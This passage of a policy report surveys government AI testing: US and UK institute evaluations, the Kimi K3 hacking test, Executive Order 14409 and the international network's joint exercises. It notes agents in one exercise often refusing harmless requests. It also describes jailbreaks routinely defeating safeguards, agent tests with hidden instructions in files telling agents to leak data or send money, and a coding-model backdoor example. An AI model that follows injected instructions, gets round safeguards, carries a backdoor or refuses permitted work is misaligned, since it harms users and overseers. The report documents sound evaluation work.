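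US AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra software, the model did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing a model without tools can therefore seriously underestimate what a user could do with it.

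US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other AI systems had the same weakness, and that developers may have further protections against misuse. Anthropic knew the findings before it released the model. The institutes had no power to delay the release and had not set a performance level that the model had to reach.

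In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities in a short time, at much lower cost than paying people to do the same tasks. Users with more time would probably find better techniques. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Most of the British hacking challenges were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. Two were at expert level, and none were at the level of a state's hackers.

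These limits make a low score less informative than a high one. Breaking into a system during a short test shows that a model has that ability, but failing may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool.

### Continuing work with OpenAI

The two institutes later went beyond one-off tests before a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the July 2025 release. It found two previously unknown flaws that a skilled attacker could have used to take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

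UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. The teams met about weekly. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of some of its filters in response.

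OpenAI argued that continuing work of this kind can go deeper than a single test before release. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft made a similar point about its own agreements with the two institutes. Both companies have an interest in showing that cooperation works, but OpenAI admitted specific flaws in its products, which makes its account more credible.

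### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

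The centre also renegotiated its older partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

NIST said the work was mainly about national security and international competition in AI. Developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, so its staff can measure what the models can do rather than how often they refuse requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which makes the tests more useful to American security agencies but probably reduces what the centre can share with foreign partners.

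In June 2026, the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for review. OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and the NIST centre published the results of another joint test on 23 July 2026, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, by 27 July. The institutes could therefore test it without an agreement for early access. They tested only its hacking abilities and reported one shared set of results instead of separate American and British ones.

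The first test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, a model had to develop an exploit, a working method of attack, and it earned credit for the stages it reached. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

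In the second test, the model had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers compared it with American models, using versions of those models that had some safeguards switched off and that ordinary users cannot get. The comparison therefore measured the models' abilities, and it probably depended on access of the kind developers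 grant under voluntary agreements.

The institutes also placed the models on a common scale of hacking ability, on which a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based only on the test with 41 vulnerabilities, while the other models' positions are based on a wider range of tasks.

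The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes called their results preliminary. Their simulated network had no human defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and deliberately included a route for the attacker. A real company's network would usually be harder to attack. Even so, the change since 2024 is large. None of the models in the o1 test solved any challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. By July 2026, a model whose developer planned to let anyone download it had completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

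### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed it because he objected to parts of the text, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the government much longer to review a model (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026).

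Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending American computer systems, but its third section deals with testing frontier models. In the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA is the American electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids.

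The framework starts with a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The agencies use the tests to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". During development, a developer can ask the government whether its model is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and they might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find weaknesses in their own systems.

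Press reports have described this as a review of up to 30 days before public release. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. The order also rules out using this section of it to require a licence or approval for new models.

Trump gave NIST a consulting role in the new process and did not mention the centre at all. The centre still has its own agreements, though, and they cover more subjects:

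| | The centre's agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The centre, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, in consultation with NIST and others |
| Subject | National security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Hacking ability |
| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
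| What the public can see | Some evaluations and summaries of the agreements | The order itself, but not the tests, threshold or framework |
| Duty to take part | None | None |

Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, so the centre would be responsible for testing it before release. The centre can also test models after release and publish methods that companies and other governments can use. Its role in testing models for hacking ability is less clear, because the order does not specify whether developers should send the same model to both the centre and the NSA, or which of them would test it first.

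### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline but did not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold for covered models is classified. Although the framework itself is unclassified, the official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

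Leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the arrangement at the White House on 4 August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

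There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because attackers could learn from a published hacking test which methods the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's general rules, such as how long a review lasts and how the government must protect a company's secrets.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the EU and the US to work together. The AI Act's computing threshold is public, so anyone can estimate whether a model exceeds it, but European officials cannot check a model against the American threshold unless the US government shares it. Axios listed US allies among those waiting to see the rules.

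### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the newspaper's report and asked officials to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on Chinese models helps businesses avoid unsafe ones. He also wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the reported halt and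 reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements.

The centre published evaluations after the report, so any pause was either brief or incomplete. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the joint test of Kimi K3. All three models are Chinese, so these publications do not show whether the centre is free to publish its findings on American models.

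### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Voluntary testing can give a government help that is hard to compel. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to unreleased safeguards and its engineers' time, and changed its systems to make the tests easier. A regulator could demand documents and access to a model, but a company that fears a fine has a reason to provide no more than the law requires. The NIST centre cannot punish developers, so they can show it a weakness without creating evidence for a case against them.

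It can also be fast, as with OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to the model for safety testing.

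The main objection to these agreements is that the developer controls the terms. It can decide which version of a model to send, when, and for how long. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble with tools, and they could draw no conclusions about other versions. A developer can also refuse access to its next model. UK AISI got Mythos in April 2026 but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. This change was connected with American limits on foreign access.

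A voluntary scheme is also least effective for the companies that most need outside testing, because developers with good safeguards have little to lose by taking part, while those that have cut corners can decline. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in the new framework if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under a voluntary scheme, an outside body does the testing, but only if the company agrees to it.

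Although the system is voluntary, an American developer may find it hard to refuse to cooperate. According to Forlini, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 by applying export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. In July, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6. Other developers have presumably noticed that cooperation is safer than a dispute. This pressure makes the system stronger than its formal terms suggest, but also less predictable, because the pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time.

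Voluntary testing has a good record of finding flaws in the products of companies that want to fix them, but there is much less evidence that it would restrain a company determined to release a dangerous model. Outsiders can check little of this because the public has seen detailed results from only a few of the centre's evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", without evidence they can verify.

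Congress could make some testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A legal duty would stop developers from opting out, but it might make them more guarded with the government's testers. Lawmakers could limit that problem by keeping the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties, so that a company could report a flaw to the NIST centre without reporting it to a regulator.

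## The AI Office dialogue and the international network of institutes

The AI Office and US AISI held a technical dialogue in Washington in July 2024, and there appears to be no public record of a second. Since then, most of their visible contact has been through the International Network, a group of government AI testing bodies founded in November 2024. Its members ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025 and published their first full guidance on testing in July 2026. The EU and the US still belong to the Network, although the US took no part in the third exercise.

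### The dialogue of July 2024

In April 2024, the AI Office and US AISI agreed to begin a dialogue. They planned to exchange scientific information on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models), potential risks and future technological trends, according to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council.

Laurie Locascio, then director of NIST, and Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission's digital department, opened the dialogue at the Commerce Department on 11 July. The heads of the two bodies, Elizabeth Kelly of US AISI and Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office, led the technical discussion. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three main topics: watermarking and authentication of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good.

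Watermarking means hiding a signal in AI-generated text, images or sound that software can later detect. Authentication includes other ways of showing where a file came from, such as attaching a signed record to it. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and US AISI was already writing voluntary guidance on watermarking and authentication. Under "societal good", the participants discussed weather modelling, which can help forecast environmental disasters. The participants included experts from the American weather and ocean agency and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

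The three topics did not include testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Kelly and Sioli did discuss "key risks", but NIST did not specify which ones.

The result was modest. The two bodies said they were both interested in exploring and promoting tools for watermarking content and tracing its origin. They repeated their ambition to develop an international network of institutes, but announced no joint test or date for another meeting. Officials may have kept talking in private, or the new network may have made a separate dialogue seem unnecessary.

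### How the Network began

The plan for a network came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, announced the network's creation there, according to TIME. The Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November.

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement describes them as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and the second term can include the AI Office. The EU's membership as a single body is also consistent with the AI Act, under which the Commission supervises general-purpose models for all 27 EU countries.

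France also has its own seat. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the final member at that stage, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy therefore take part only through the EU.

The US was the Network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) describes four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few governments would object to these principles, and the members did not set a maximum level of risk for models.

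Governments and private funders pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The EU was not among them. The US pledged $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, but the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, so some of the money may never have been spent.

Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting. Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the American institute's future would hamper the new cooperation.

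### The pilot test of Llama 3.1

Before the San Francisco meeting, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, and compared their results. They wanted to learn how to run a test together, so they used public benchmarks and accepted that at least two were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

One was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, staff shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why. The institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software picked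 out the final answer in different ways, so a correct solution can lose the mark if the software cuts it off or misses the answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

For SQuAD2.0, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. The passage does not contain the answers to some of them, so the benchmark shows whether the model makes things up. Answers get an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

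F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives every word of the right answer plus an equal number of unnecessary words. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 score is about 67%. Simply telling a model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |
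| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before corrections) | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
| UK AISI | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |

On SQuAD2.0, US AISI's score for the model was more than nine points higher than the British institute's. Nobody had made a mistake, but US AISI had spent more time improving its instructions. If a law required a score of 80%, the same model would pass the US test but fail the British one. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores that different instructions produce. They also discussed registering their methods before a test begins.

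US AISI alone ran a third benchmark, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. US AISI's testers had written their worked examples only in English. Other members suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Testing in ten languages

The members took up that suggestion in their second exercise and published a summary at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google, in ten languages including English, French, Japanese, Farsi and Telugu.

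The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations, and others were jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. A third AI model classified each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of the language checked the results.

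*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap was widest for jailbreaks, where at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

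The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. It often accepted harmful answers because they included a warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge rated this acceptable, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the test.

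Even an accurately translated prompt can measure different things in different member countries, because an answer that is acceptable in one may be unacceptable in another. One prompt tested whether the models would help to violate the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would do no harm there. In Britain, the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

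The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by UK AISI, which tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from France. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the language affected the model's hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists both the US and the European Commission among the members that gave input and analysis. This is probably the clearest public example of the two sides working on the same test of a dangerous capability, although the summary contains no hacking scores.

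This time, the members agreed on their instructions in advance and used the same British software, Inspect. They spent less time reconciling results than in the pilot.

### Testing AI agents

The third exercise covered AI agents. The Network published its first results in July 2025, during a meeting in Vancouver. Every member except the US took part. The published reports do not explain the US absence, but the US government had renamed its institute and given it new instructions the month before.

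Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These tests used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user was honest, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Other requests looked harmless but contained a trap, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

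In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures do not measure safety alone, so they are less alarming than they look beside the language tests. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate its tools, and failures to carry out harmless tasks were common. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

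Canadian researchers found that agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, they will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A high safety score can mean that a model has good safeguards or that it is bad at the task, so testers need to measure ability as well.

The AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests in the network's third joint testing exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Office had not had this role in either earlier exercise. Its staff also helped analyse the agents' transcripts, along with staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*).

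The three testers gave two open-weight models, called E and F, the challenges in Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another benchmark, InterCode. They tried each task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. All three began with the same settings and then changed one at a time to see how much it mattered:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cybench instead of InterCode | Fell from 57–68% to 8–11% |
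| Twice as many tokens | Almost none |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further gain in certainty |
| Different instructions | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | No significant effect, but the agents used far more tokens |
| Higher temperature | Fell for one model |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt model E and had little effect on model F, but their list of key findings swaps the two models. The detailed results are probably right because they include the data. On InterCode, model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

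Some failures had little to do with the models. In the transcripts, the testers found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. A government that attributed such failures to the model could underestimate what the model can do.

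Although the US did not take part, the testers, including European officials, used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and published online. The exercise also gave the AI Office practice in evaluating models, which it can now do itself under the AI Act.

### The change of name

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The group then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep pace with the technology.

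The Network dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, according to Hersey and Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The British and American institutes had both done so earlier that year. In 2026, NIST also removed the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, saying the change would help carry out President Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026).

The new name describes the joint exercises fairly well, since they had always focused mainly on how to test, but it fits the founding mission less well. In 2024, the members wanted a shared understanding of safety risks and ways to reduce them, whereas their later statements put more weight on measurement, trust and the adoption of AI. The name change probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,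 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests.

### The consensus of February 2026

In February 2026, the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on for automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight:

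- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
- Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
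- Report uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Much of the list follows from the joint exercises. Staff had found the errors in the pilot by reading transcripts, and the language tests had shown that safeguards that work in English may not work in other languages. CAISI also strongly influenced the list. NIST noted that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including draft guidelines it had recently published for comment.

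The list does not specify which dangers governments should test for or what they should do if a model performs badly. A European regulator and an American agency with no power over developers can therefore both follow it without changing their policies.

The members left five questions open, and some members later published papers with their own answers. These include *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, and *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore AISI. France's institute wrote about priorities.

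| Open question | A member's answer by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm? | None announced |
| What should testers do first when money, people and time are short? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, then start with quick tests |
| How much should testers publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but not sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or hacking |
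| How flexible should report templates be? | None announced |
| How should testers assess a whole AI system and not only the model inside it? | Singapore: use realistic settings and combine grading by rules, AI models and people |

If a test of hacking ability is too sensitive to publish, the EU and the US can compare results only if they trust each other with the details.

### The guidance of July 2026

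The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference, and completed their first guidance document (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the problem the pilot found with SQuAD2.0. It recommends always grading answers in the same way. Instructions may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. Evaluators should record each change to the instructions and its effect. If they use an AI judge, they should compare its grades with those of people on a representative sample.

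The members built their document on NIST's guidelines for automated tests and also pointed evaluators to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The document therefore draws on both American and European ideas about what makes a good test. However, using it is voluntary and does not make a test valid under EU law.

The members kept its scope narrow, leaving out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, assessments of how a model tends to behave, and guidance on interpreting results. It covers agents only briefly, although many of the practices apply to them. Yet in the same month, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network, which an automated question-and-answer test could not have shown. The members plan to work on agents next.

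### Whether shared measurement outlasts shared policy

The Trade and Technology Council has not met since April 2024, but the EU and the US have so far both remained in the international network of institutes through a change of American president and changes to the network's name and coordinator.

One reason is that measurement requires less agreement. Two governments can agree on how to count successful attacks without agreeing on how many should keep a model off the market. The work is also useful to both sides, because NIST can spread its methods abroad and the AI Office gains skills it needs to enforce the AI Act. It is fairly cheap, and specialists can do it without involving their ministers.

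But the direct dialogue between the AI Office and US AISI did not continue, at least in public, even though it covered technical and uncontroversial subjects such as weather forecasting and watermarking. The Network may have lasted partly because it has ten members. When the US stayed out of the third exercise, the others could still finish it, whereas a dialogue between two bodies stops when one of them loses interest.

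The Network has also avoided the hardest disagreements. Its members have mostly tested open-weight models on public benchmarks, so they have not had to share secrets about unreleased American models. Deciding what to measure is political too, and the members have not agreed on a common list of risks to test for.

A stricter test of the cooperation would be whether one government relies on another's results. For example, the AI Office could accept an evaluation by the NIST centre instead of repeating it, but neither body has announced such an arrangement.

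## The renaming of the US institute and the change in American policy

The NIST centre has changed its name twice since Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, kept its testing work, removed several broader tasks and added the job of resisting foreign regulation of American technology. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the wording of its duties barely changed.

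### The quarrel over European rules

The Trump administration attacked European technology rules before it renamed the institute. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms deal with illegal content, and its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with legal costs. The EU signed the summit's declaration, but the US and Britain declined to.

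Vance also argued that heavy regulation of AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a passage quoted in the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups may not be able to. This is a fair objection to many rules, but a weaker one to the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, because those apply mainly to models trained with more computation than most start-ups can afford.

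American officials also complained that European digital laws single out American companies. The laws apply to any company above certain thresholds, wherever it is based, but most companies of that size are American. Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations.

The EU-US trade statement of August 2025 settled little of this. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without saying which barriers were unjustified. The EU confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern. The statement did not mention the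 AI Act. The Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation, and within days Trump again threatened tariffs on countries with such laws.

### The institute's work before June 2025

When the Department of Commerce (2023) announced US AISI, it put the institute in charge of the government's efforts on "AI safety and trust". The institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and write standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide environments where researchers could study new risks and address known effects of AI. Its partners would include universities, companies, civil society and similar institutes in allied countries.

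US AISI published a strategy in May 2024 to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions that work on them. Its leaders argued that safety would speed up innovation, because people adopt technology they trust.

The institute already had a large role in national security. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The memorandum directed the institute to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also listed two dangers that involve less human control: models that carry out malicious acts by themselves, and models that automate the development of other dangerous models.

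### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description fit US AISI poorly, since it had no power to regulate or censor anyone. Lutnick may have had in mind Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

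The statement gave the centre six duties. Set beside the founding announcement and the memorandum of 2024, they show what stayed and what changed:

| Task | US AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes | Yes |
| Main contact for developers | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance and voluntary standards | On safety, security and testing | Mainly on security |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
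| Test environments for outside researchers | Yes | Not listed |
| Working with civil society | Yes | Not listed |
| Relations with other countries | Coordinate with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| International standards | Not a separate task | Ensure American "dominance" |
| Models from adversaries | Not listed | Assess their abilities, weaknesses and hidden behaviour |
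| International competition in AI | Not listed | Assess who is ahead |

The work on adversaries' models includes looking for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a system misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. For example, a coding model could write secure software for most users but insert a weakness whenever a file mentions a particular company. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because the model would behave well until the trigger appeared.

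The government still does some of the work that was removed from the list. NIST, for instance, still works on detecting deepfakes through a programme that helps forensic examiners judge whether an image or recording is genuine. Cooperation with allies also continued. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed UK AISI among the centre's partners, and the centre had hosted the International Network in San Diego three months earlier.

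The centre's relations with Europe changed more. US AISI's task was to "align and coordinate" its work with allied institutes. Lutnick told the centre to represent American interests and protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. The AI Office enforces such a regulation, so its closest technical partner in Washington must now argue against part of the Office's work. The two bodies can still compare methods for testing hacking ability. But if the AI Office told the centre that it was struggling to evaluate a particular kind of model, American officials could cite this against the regulation.

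It is unclear how much weight the centre gives this duty. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, summarises Lutnick's instructions in six points, which include American dominance of standards but leave out foreign regulation. Dominance is difficult to achieve by instruction because each country has one vote in the main international standards bodies, and the EU has 27 member countries. The US therefore has to persuade other members, for example by offering a good first draft.

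The centre's focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological weapons, also comes from Lutnick's statement. A tester can demonstrate these risks fairly directly by asking a model to break into a computer or answer questions about pathogens. The risk that a model might escape human control is harder to demonstrate in advance, and Lutnick did not mention it.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

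The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 recommendations, and NIST is named in more than 25 of them. The plan's three main aims are faster innovation, more data centres and energy, and American leadership abroad. In the introduction, the White House argued: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards."

Lutnick had given the centre general duties seven weeks earlier, and the plan added specific work, usually to share with other agencies:

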